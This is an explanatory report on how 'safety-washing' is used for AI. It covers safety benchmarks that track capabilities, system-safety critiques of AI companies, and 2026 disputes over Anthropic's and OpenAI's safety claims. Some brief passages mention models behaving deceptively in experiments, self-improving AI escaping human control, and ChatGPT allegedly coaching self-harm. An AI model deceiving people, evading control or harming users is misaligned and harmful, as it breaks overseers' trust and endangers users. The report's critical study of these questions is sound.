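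They found that a benchmark's format matters too. Benchmarks that use an AI model to grade written answers produced similar rankings, even when they covered different subjects. In one analysis, after the researchers accounted for this kind of grading, benchmarks on the same subject were no more alike than benchmarks on different subjects.

Test format may explain some of the high correlations in the 2024 paper, since most of its capability tests were multiple choice. TruthfulQA fits this explanation only partly. Its correlation with capabilities fell when models wrote their own answers but rose again when the answers also had to be informative.

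Correlations are also uncertain when they are based on few models. In the R-Judge study, the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 85% for the first nine models and 16% for 20. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between specificity and AgentHarm safety in their first seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but the correlation was 2% when they had 18. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

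The 2024 paper's sample of 26 chat models is much better than a sample of seven, but still not large. By a standard approximation that treats the models as independent, a measured correlation of 33%, like that of the bias test Discrim-Eval, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to over 60%. The true value could therefore be on either side of the paper's 40% line between low and higher correlations. A measured correlation of 81% is more clearly above the line, because the same calculation puts the true value above 60%.

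### Who uses the test now?

It is unclear how many new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities, as the 2024 paper recommended. Wang and colleagues and Desai and colleagues audited existing benchmarks, so their studies show that other researchers have taken up the question, but not that benchmark designers have changed their habits. The computing time required is becoming a weaker reason not to report the correlation, because Desai and colleagues have published all their results, which took about 1,050 hours on high-end chips. The designer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings with relatively little computing time.

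Wang and colleagues also went beyond the original test, which measures only how much a benchmark has in common with capability. They removed the part of each safety ranking that MMLU and GPQA could predict, then checked whether the remainder agreed with a different safety test. For AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, the remaining correlation was 72% across 19 models, which is evidence that AgentHarm measures something besides general knowledge. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 17% to 97%, and both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so some agreement is expected.

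GPQA's role has changed. Its creators hoped its difficulty would allow "realistic scalable oversight experiments," but Ren and colleagues concluded that it was a capability test. Two years later, Wang and colleagues included GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 GPQA questions, in the capability measure they checked safety benchmarks against. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists its new flagship model's 96% score on GPQA Diamond among the general capability results.

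This later use supports the 2024 paper's classification of GPQA, but it isn't evidence of safety-washing, because a company that lists GPQA under general capability is labeling it correctly. The questions can still be useful for oversight research despite the high score. Researchers who want to know whether people can supervise an AI system more knowledgeable than themselves need a system that can answer the questions, and GPT-6 Astra answers nearly all of them correctly. They would judge an oversight method by whether people reached the right answers with the model's help, which the model's own score doesn't measure.

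## What do AI ethics and system safety critics mean by it?

On November 1 and 2, 2023, the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three weeks later, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and public values, published an opinion piece that applied the term to the summit, *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The piece showed no obvious influence from the alignment forums. It complained that politicians were lending the authority of "safety" to people who did not practice safety engineering, while harms that AI was already causing went unchecked.

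The author is almost certainly Roel Dobbe, who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology. AlgoSoc credits two highlighted quotations to him, and both repeat sentences from the body of the piece. Dobbe also made the same main arguments under his own name in 2025.

### The argument about Bletchley Park

Dobbe first discussed who got to speak about safety. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had interviewed Elon Musk about what governments should do. Dobbe called this an alarm bell for safety engineers because, in his view, Musk had ignored regulations and the advice of his own safety engineers at Tesla and Twitter, "with fatal consequences." He also cited Politico's reporting on billionaire-backed policy fellows who promoted concern about existential risk within the American and British governments. Groups that AI systems had already harmed had not been invited to the summit. Rachel Coldicutt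 had raised a similar worry in her newsletter before the summit, writing that whoever set the rules for AI would gain great power.

Dobbe also argued, on engineering grounds, that more reliable software is not necessarily safer. OpenAI's Superalignment team used human feedback to make a model's output more acceptable and reliable. But software becomes dangerous, Dobbe argued, when it grows so complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do, and so nobody can vouch for it. Engineers call this the "curse of flexibility." Dobbe thought it applied to all "frontier models," the most capable general-purpose models, and concluded that a "safe frontier model" was an oxymoron. In his view, safety methods that work only on the model gave it a "safety veneer."

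Dobbe therefore rejected proposals to license or certify such models, and compared OpenAI to the Peanut Corporation of America. When that company's peanuts tested positive for salmonella, its chief executive had them retested until a result came back negative. Nine people died, and the executive received a 28-year prison sentence. Dobbe expected AI companies to treat tests for misinformation or hate speech the same way.

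The peanut case is at least as good an argument for independent testing as it is against certification. Aviation, one of the fields Dobbe recommended as a model, also relies on certification. But *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) points out that aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, and that there is no standard test for a "generic" vehicle. Dobbe's objection is strongest against certifying a model before anyone knows what people will use it for.

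He called the present harms that the summit had left out well documented, but said little about what they were. Other critics gave examples. Crooked Timber (2023), an academic group blog, listed errors that had caused people to lose their state benefits and mistranslations that had led officials to refuse asylum. Marsh, in *AI Safety Summit*, an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, pointed to harmful automated decisions about welfare payments and credit scores. Both make an equivalent criticism without relying on the term "safety-washing."

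Dobbe used the word only in the title and in one sentence, where he wrote that the policy discussion was "looking increasingly like an effort of 'safety washing.'" He didn't define it, but the context suggests he meant using the language of safety to make a technology look under control, without the methods that would justify that impression. He also thought companies would benefit, because licensing would help them keep their products secret and protect their market power.

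### Safety as a property of the whole system

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) was a response to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had written ahead of the Paris summit. In it, Dobbe explained system safety, the branch of engineering he wanted governments to learn from. Following Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, he defined it as managing hazards by finding them, evaluating them, and eliminating or controlling them through design and procedures. A model is only one component of the "system", which also includes the people who operate and oversee the technology, their instructions and training, and the organization around them.

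This is why Dobbe separates safety from reliability. A component is reliable if it does what it is supposed to do, and engineers can test that on the component alone. He gave one example of each quality without the other:

- Reliable but unsafe: a facial recognition system may identify people very accurately, and someone who wants to persecute a group can use it for exactly that reason.
- Unreliable but safe: AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights can still be safe because real-time measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

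The International AI Safety Report defined an AI system's safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs." Dobbe thought this definition left out most of what determines whether anyone gets hurt. It also affected who would be blamed. The report discussed malfunctions that cause harm the user didn't intend, but a developer who knows about a malfunction can foresee that harm, and Dobbe warned against leaving ordinary users responsible for it. He acknowledged that the report recommended system safety approaches, though not in its summary.

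His "oxymoron" claim is harder to defend on his own terms. If safety belongs to a whole system in use, then a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and calling frontier models "unsafe-by-design" makes the same mistake as calling them safe. He was more careful in 2025, when he raised the question of whether general-purpose AI is fundamentally unsafe and answered "in some ways, yes," because generality brings complexity, which creates hazards. He suggested using simpler models for many safety-critical jobs.

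By this standard, a company that calls its model safe because the model passed some tests is claiming more than the tests can show, even if the tests have nothing to do with capabilities. But nearly every safety claim that AI companies make about a model fails this standard, including careful and sincere ones, so it can't distinguish the worst offenders from the rest.

### The same complaint in other words

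Dobbe is the only AI ethics or safety engineering scholar found to have used "safety-washing" about AI, apart from academics who took the word from the 2024 benchmark paper. He did not use it in his 2025 response. Others in these fields more often complain that AI companies have co-opted the word "safety."

On Twitter in March 2023, eight months before Dobbe's piece, safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf criticized the machine learning community's "rampant co-opting and misuse" of terms such as "safety" and "red teaming." Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, recommended Khlaaf's work as actual safety work and called the co-opted "AI safety" the opposite (Gebru and Khlaaf 2023).

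Khlaaf later developed the complaint with Sarah Myers West at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The two accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of "safety revisionism," or replacing established safety methods with looser ones under the same names.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. It must show that the system meets a target derived from how much risk society will accept. For example, a protective system at "Safety Integrity Level 3" must fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set targets, so that the company decides both how safe the system must be and whether it is safe enough. They also criticize claims that a model will not cause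 "large-scale catastrophe," because companies don't quantify the claim or define "catastrophe."

*Red teaming* in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond. In AI it usually means prompting a model to produce harmful output, then adjusting the model. This can find flaws, but it doesn't test the organization, and it is hard to say what harm a flaw would cause without knowing how the model will be used.

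Their main concern is military AI. They fear that officials who recognize terms from defense engineering will assume that a product meets defense standards, and will approve systems with only "a veneer of safety." This has the structure of a safety-washing accusation, because a signal misleads an audience that values safety about the actual engineering. They allow that the weakening of standards may be inadvertent, so their charge doesn't require intent.

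These critics are less convincing when they say that safety organizations, like companies, are working to speed up military adoption of AI. Some of the people most worried about extinction, such as the campaigners at ControlAI, want to hold AI back.

These critics did not all arrive at the argument independently. Dobbe was one of AI Now's first postdoctoral researchers, and he and Khlaaf both draw on the older discipline of engineering software for dangerous settings. Their agreement shows that people trained in that discipline recognize the problem, but not that separate fields have reached the same conclusion.

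Deepak P. (2024), a computer scientist in Belfast, used the phrase "veneer of safety" in *AI Safety* to raise a different concern. He considered a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons linked to race or gender. If the system gives no reasons, the applicant has little to support a complaint, and nobody else sees that anything went wrong. Deepak P. argued that the governments promoting AI safety after Bletchley did not require systems to explain such decisions, so a discriminatory system could pass as "safe AI" as long as its harm stayed invisible. He noted that the British AI safety institute's founding paper mentioned "harms to people," but he found hardly any practical plan to address them.

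Tech Policy Press' *The siren song of AI safety* makes a political version of this argument. It draws on the history of American criminal justice, where reformers who couldn't challenge punishment itself ended up arguing over whether officials administered it fairly. Activists against harmful AI could likewise be limited to audits and risk assessments. The article still grants that AI should be safe and that many people are making it safer.

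### How tests became reassurance

Two academic studies examine how safety language works in public, though neither uses "safety-washing" as its term.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, asked why people trust companies' claims that their language models are safe. They reviewed existing technical research on alignment and red teaming, then interpreted it with a theory from security studies about *securitization*. In the version they use, organizations manage public unease through visible routines, and these routines put the organizations in a position to make claims about security.

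The technical half of their argument concerns a common training cycle. People rank a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those rankings. They use its predictions to adjust the first model. Red teamers then look for harmful answers that remain, and developers train against whatever they find and repeat the process.

Spelda and Stritecky explain why this can't guarantee safety. People's rankings are inconsistent and incomplete, and the second model may generalize from them badly. Testing can't cover everything either. Even an ordinary program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion (2³⁰) possible paths, and a language model accepts far more varied input. Fine-tuning can also undo the safety training, and fewer than 100 examples were enough in one experiment they cite.

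Spelda and Stritecky argue that the routine of aligning and red-teaming a model filled the gap between what the tools could do and what the public wanted to hear. They say this changed the image of AI safety and "paved the way" for governments to accept these methods, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did by including red teaming. Citing other researchers, they say red teaming can become "security theater."

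The technical half of Spelda and Stritecky's argument is strong, but it shows only that nobody can guarantee a model's safety. A company misleads people if it implies such a guarantee, but they say that companies tacitly acknowledge the limits of their tools while promising more research. The political half is an interpretation. They raise the possibility that red teaming entered the executive order through a successful partnership between government and industry, and their method can't rule it out. Officials may also have chosen red teaming because they had nothing better.

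### Counting OpenAI's words

In the second study, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo collected 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025, and reviewed 180 research publications. They counted words belonging to 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases, and read the texts that mentioned ethics.

In 2024, the website articles used "safe," "safety" and related forms 687 times and "risk" 386 times, but words such as "ethics" and "ethical" only seven times. Over the whole period, only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) contained any ethics word. The article with the most ethics words was about a new compliance chief, and it mentioned ethics because the word had been in his job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety," but only seven of them used an ethics word in the text.

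The vocabulary of academic ethics was nearly absent from OpenAI's website. It was more common in research publications, where 31 of 180 (17.2%) used it. Two of the three publications that used it most had outside co-authors, which suggests that OpenAI's language depended partly on its partners and readers.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found "significant ethics washing," but their counts don't establish this. OpenAI hardly mentioned ethics, which makes it an odd example of ethics washing. It talked about safety constantly, but calling that safety-washing would require comparing what OpenAI said with what it did, which the researchers leave to future work. A company that talked about safety this often would produce the same counts whether its safety work was excellent or nonexistent.

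Word counts can also mislead. The study found a surge in "policy" in 2017 and 2018, but most of those mentions had nothing to do with government. In reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. An article about unfair treatment of users may also not contain the word "ethics." Yearly totals rise when a company publishes more, although that can't explain why "safety" outnumbered "ethics" by about a hundred to one in the same year.

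The study does show which words OpenAI chose to describe its responsibilities to the public. This supports the critics' narrower claim that safety has become the main frame for discussing harm from AI, at least at one influential company.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Researchers focused on catastrophic risk reply that future dangers are real and that working on them doesn't deny present harm. Before the summit, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's taskforce on frontier AI, made the practical case in a progress report quoted in *On the UK summit*. He expected a few companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024, and warned that greater capability could increase risks. Hogarth was concerned about the following year, whereas Crooked Timber had described the summit as looking "hundreds of years" ahead.

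Dobbe wrote that only science fiction offered proof of the superintelligence scenarios. Even in 2023, that claim didn't address worries about people using AI for cyberattacks or weapons, which don't require superintelligence. By 2025, Spelda and Stritecky, themselves critics of the industry, were citing early experiments on models that behave deceptively.

Two well-known statements make the reply less reassuring. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that being replaced by a smarter digital intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination." Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter." Both men ranked present harms lower without denying that they exist, and critics object to that ranking. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes both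 statements as evidence that the field treats harm to Black people as too small to count as catastrophe.

Part of Dobbe's argument holds regardless of which risks take priority. He recommended system safety for "both existing and emerging" risks, and someone who fears extinction could agree that we learn too little about the company and institutions around a model by testing it. His piece combines two separate disagreements, one about method and one about priorities.

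Whether safety work neglects present harms depends heavily on what counts as safety work. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

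But Silva and Oduro put each paper in a single category. Their definitions assigned discrimination to ethics, and misuse, loss of control and catastrophe to safety, so a paper mainly about racist chatbots would usually count as ethics. The gap between 11% and 78% partly results from that choice, which they call their main design decision. Their finding also doesn't show that safety research took money or attention away from ethics research, since both could have grown.

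Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, counted discrimination and hate speech as part of safety and reached very different results. They searched for keywords in papers from leading AI conferences and in technical documents from seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This category had been a primary safety concern for the developers from the start and was one of the two most common safety topics in the papers. They found over 2,000 safety papers in 2025 alone, nearly as many as Silva and Oduro found in six years at a largely overlapping set of conferences. In their view, the neglected present harms were instead addiction to AI assistants and the loss of skills that people stop practicing.

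A keyword search shows whether a developer mentioned a problem, but not whether it fixed it. Silva and Oduro help reconcile the two studies by noting that companies' frameworks for when to hold back a model mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as partial exceptions. A company can therefore test for discrimination and report the result under "safety" without committing to act on it.

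### Who took the word from whom?

Safety engineers used the word "safety" before alignment researchers did. Khlaaf and Myers West trace safety engineering methods to nuclear engineers in the Cold War, and cite an international standard that defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable." On this view, alignment researchers took a word that implied tested methods and applied it to speculation about what models might intend.

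People worried about extinction can make the accusation in reverse. Lizka Vaintrob warned about companies substituting fairness for safety, but conceded in the comments on *Beware safety-washing* that she might be bringing in a broader concern about "who gets to use the word 'safety.'" A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* wanted alliances with people who don't expect superintelligence soon, but feared that these would descend into "safety washing" or corporate talk of "trust and safety." The commenter thought companies had diluted the word "safety" by applying it to ordinary product policy.

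The critics of existential risk also disagree with each other about what "safety" should cover. Khlaaf and Myers West describe it as protecting human lives, the environment and critical assets, which doesn't obviously include protecting people from unfair rejection for a job. Dobbe lists fairness and justice among the values that system safety methods can serve "beyond safety itself." Silva and Oduro, by contrast, argue that nothing should be called safe while it leaves racism against Black people unaddressed. Deepak P. doubts that "safety" is an adequate goal and would rather judge AI by its effect on society. If a company announced a fix for a biased hiring tool as an advance in AI safety, both a strict safety engineer and someone worried about extinction might object.

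## How have journalists and rival AI companies used the word?

Journalists often accuse AI companies of exaggerating their commitment to safety, but they seldom call it "safety-washing." Only two dated direct uses in the press turned up, neither of them in a major English-language news outlet:

- May 2025: Pratima H (2025), in *Red Herrings, where Red Flags should be!*, told readers of the Indian trade magazine DataQuest that AI washing was serious but that "AI Safety-washing" deserved an extra frown. The article compared the practice to packaging hats as helmets, asked whether people were measuring safety with the right tape, and cited the 2024 benchmark paper.
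- Mid-September 2026: a columnist for a Turkish business newspaper used the English word for AI companies' warnings about their own products, in Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ*.

Two more direct uses come from outside the press. A 2023 opinion piece on the Bletchley summit, published by AlgoSoc, used the term. In a newsletter post, *Anthropic delenda est*, Holly Elmore accused Anthropic of "safety washing frontier AI development." She argued that the company had popularized the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it.

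### Window dressing, marketing and a "safety act"

Equivalent accusations that don't use the word are much easier to find. In July 2024 OpenAI announced that it would work with Los Alamos National Laboratory on how models such as GPT-4o could safely help with biological research, and repeatedly mentioned the laboratory's safety record. The next day an anonymous spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had created an internal scale for tracking its progress toward artificial general intelligence. The Verge wrote that the week's safety announcements appeared to be "defensive window dressing" in response to growing criticism.

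An OpenAI spokesperson, Taya Christianson, told The Verge that the company was proud of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems," as Tech Edition reported. That claim is hard to check because OpenAI would have to compare its systems with everyone else's. The Verge's claim about OpenAI's motive is also hard to check. The Verge inferred the motive from the timing, but a company that critics accuse of neglecting safety has a reason to announce safety work whether or not the work is good.

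Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, also from 2024, describes a slower process. Executives give a safety team priority for a while, then lose enthusiasm and gradually cut its funding. Some of its idealistic employees speak out. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganization and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer saw versions of this at Meta and on Google's AI ethics team before it happened at OpenAI. The company may have been sincere when it set up the team, but it starts safety-washing if it keeps taking credit for the team after cutting the funding.

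OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recalls that about six people familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that the team never received it. The sources were anonymous, but their claim is far more specific than "window dressing," and OpenAI could refute it by publishing how much computing power the team received.

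Nolan's article is mainly about a March 2025 post in which OpenAI explained its approach to safety. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the company, told Fortune that the post felt like "marketing" and was a way to hype artificial general intelligence. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

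In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt to make the model sound more powerful than it was. In the 2025 post OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution." Brundage, a former employee who had helped plan the release, replied that the caution had been sensible and that many security experts had thanked the company for it. He accused OpenAI of playing down the danger, and feared it was setting up a standard under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

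Anthropic faced a similar accusation in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped the company's 2023 promise to stop training a model, and not to release it, if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors were "blazing ahead." Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers paused, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* found some truth in this argument but called it a "spurious justification" for dropping "a central pillar of its safety act."

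In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition*, Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had accused the industry of co-opting the word "safety," says that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thinks its policies had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected ordinary harms, such as chatbot errors.

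"Act" and "veneer" imply that Anthropic never meant its promise, but the revision doesn't prove that. A company can make a promise sincerely and abandon it when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic also published the change, so anyone who read the new policy knew that the promise was gone. It is harder to tell whether investors and customers kept trusting the company because of a promise it no longer made.

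### When the warning is the advertisement

In September 2026 the argument moved from promises to warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X that called for a pause in AI development. The post drew more than 100 million views in a day, according to Ekonomim. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier." He argued that capabilities were advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and warned that models able to seize control of the whole internet might be only six to 12 months away.

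Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that democratic countries agree on common safety standards, and that those countries then negotiate limits with others, including China. He committed Anthropic only to the first of these steps. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Ekonomim's columnist mentioned hopes of a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

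The columnist thought hypocrisy was too simple an explanation and compared the companies' behavior to *moral licensing*, a psychological effect in which people who have just done something virtuous feel freer to do something questionable. In the same way, a company that has warned the public about its technology can feel freer to go back to building it the following week. The columnist acknowledged that the research is about individuals, that psychologists still dispute the size of the effect, and that this was only an analogy.

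The same warning may also appeal to investors. In most industries, an executive who said the company's product could kill people would ruin its share price, but the columnist argued that investors in AI take such a statement as evidence that the technology is powerful. The company then appears to be both the source of the danger and the only expert who can protect people from it.

The column defines safety-washing as using the language of safety in place of concrete, verifiable measures that cost something. Amodei's warning fits the general definition in an unusual way, because he was calling AI more dangerous than most people assumed. The warning improves the company's image, since customers and officials may trust a developer more for being frank about the risks.

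Whether the executives were sincere did not matter to the columnist, who asked what the warning had cost them:

- Had the company delayed a model or stopped a training run?
- Had it given an independent auditor real access and published the findings?
- Had it tied executives' bonuses to safety?
- Did its share prospectus list breaking its safety commitments as a material risk?

According to the column, a company that breaks its promises builds up a "commitment debt" that never appears on its balance sheet. Outsiders can answer these questions more easily than they can find out what an executive believes. But cost is only a rough guide to safety. A company could lose money on a pause that made nothing safer, and a cheap fix might prevent a serious accident. The column also came out within days of Amodei's essay, too early for most of these measures to have happened.

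Other writers made similar accusations that month. Legum (2026) called Amodei's solutions "relatively toothless" in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development. The British politician Darren Jones wrote in a letter that opinions ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" before the companies went public. He thought governments had to step in either way, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

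### What the companies stood to gain

The fullest news report on the companies' motives, the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (September 27, 2026), does not use the word "safety-washing." Its reporter, Garance Burke, asked experts, analysts and former government evaluators what the companies might gain from describing their own models as dangerous, and got several different answers.

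Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the companies were courting investors before their share sales and the American midterm elections. He argued that by presenting themselves as the safest bet, they could also hold back smaller competitors and build a "moat" around the largest firms, "using the safety as the reason."

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought talk of extinction gave the companies a more comfortable topic and drew attention away from mass surveillance, hacking incidents and the military use of AI, which already helps to kill people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and had counseled Coxon before his resignation, fears extinction himself, but he thought the companies were dissipating the political will for action that had built up when they should have channeled it into something good.

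Conrad Stosz said the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He had led the center, the federal agency that tests models companies submit voluntarily. He now works at Transluce, which evaluates models for several of these companies, so he has a professional interest in how they choose evaluators.

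An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. She added that people want to know that companies are developing AI safely, and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves."

Anthropic's reply is some evidence that the company did not invent its position to sell shares. It doesn't answer Rolfes, because a company can sincerely hold a view for years and still profit from it. OpenAI's reply is a better answer to Ekonomim's questions, since a company that pauses training loses time in a race with its competitors. But it doesn't meet Stosz's objection, which is about who checks, because OpenAI starts and ends the pause by itself.

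Amodei later gave a longer answer to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had questioned what Anthropic really stood for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that Amodei listed decisions such as delaying a model called Mythos, filtering requests about biology very aggressively, clashing with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Amodei added that anyone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had sacrificed a lot through these decisions, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the decision. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the promise that Anthropic dropped in February. By Ekonomim's standard, Anthropic's warnings were therefore not empty talk, but its sacrifices did not include giving up the race.

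It is also unclear how much the warnings helped the companies. In August, Fortune (2026) compared Amodei with airlines, which learned to stop using the word "safe" in public because it reminds people of crashes. By this account, Amodei's warnings had worked on one audience of engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors. In a later lawsuit, described in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, several nonprofit groups quoted executives' warnings of catastrophe to argue that five AI developers knew they couldn't control their products.

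A commercial motive also doesn't make a warning false. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which studies monopoly power, said that many people in the industry hold their views on safety "very genuinely." He still saw a conflict of interest, because cheaper models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, threaten the leading American companies. Stricter rules could protect those companies even if their executives cared only about safety.

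### Do AI companies say it about each other?

A search found no one at an AI company using "safety-washing" about a competitor. The closest example is from early 2026, when Amodei made an equivalent accusation, calling OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon "safety theater."

Amodei had a reason to make the accusation whether or not it was true. Futurism reported that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Officials had reportedly threatened to cut the company off because it insisted that nobody use its technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal to back down would look principled if OpenAI's protections were theater, but unnecessary if OpenAI could get similar protections and keep the Pentagon happy. To check the accusation, someone would have to find out whether OpenAI's safeguards could stop the uses they were supposed to prevent, and who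 would know if they failed.

Other industry leaders have criticized talk of AI risk without accusing a rival of faking its safety work. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with President Trump in September 2026 that there had been excessive alarmism about AI. By contrast, Elon Musk, whose company competes with both Anthropic and OpenAI, said on a podcast that when people at those companies say their models are very dangerous, "I think we should believe them." Research for this report found no direct use of the term by Musk or by Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher who is skeptical of such warnings.

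In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He meant that Anthropic was frightening officials into writing rules that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that the accusation also suited some of Anthropic's competitors, but judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it." He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but called the company one of the worst offenders at "tractability washing," apparently meaning that it makes the problem of controlling AI look more solvable than it is. Shapira argued that everyone else will feel free to build AI if a company this worried is still building it.

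People from other AI companies did join a public accusation against Anthropic in November 2026. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short text called the MisAnthropic Statement. It had at least 80 signatories, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning that AI systems which improve themselves could escape human control while racing to build such systems first. The signatories included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their signatures don't make this an accusation by either company, and most of the prominent signatories were academics and campaigners.

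The signatories also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* cites one piece of evidence that investors could check in the company's filing for the share sale. The filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Anthropic's model Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a potential competitive advantage. Anthropic also warned the public about the dangers of this process. Both statements can be true, but someone who heard only one of them would get a misleading picture.

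Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that a company cannot convincingly call itself safe while it weakens earlier commitments. This complaint is broader than the one in the 2024 benchmark paper he co-wrote. As Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out, his statement criticizes Anthropic's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. Anthropic did not immediately reply to The National.

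### Eight states take OpenAI to court

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. The Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of violating consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. No court has ruled on these allegations.

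The states say that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a safe tool for young people without properly disclosing the risks, and misled people into thinking that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. According to the lawsuits, the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said, "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans."

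Neely, a former lawyer who advises companies on AI, writes in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026) that the legal theory is about what OpenAI said, not whether its model is dangerous. But the states also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance by exposing residents to risks, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports. Only the claim that OpenAI deceived people resembles safety-washing. In principle, a court could find that ChatGPT had harmed people without finding that OpenAI had misled anyone about it.

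The states are trying to recover the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, so they may have to estimate part of what the company gained. They also want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Another demand, which has little to do with consumers, is to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that these models share human values.

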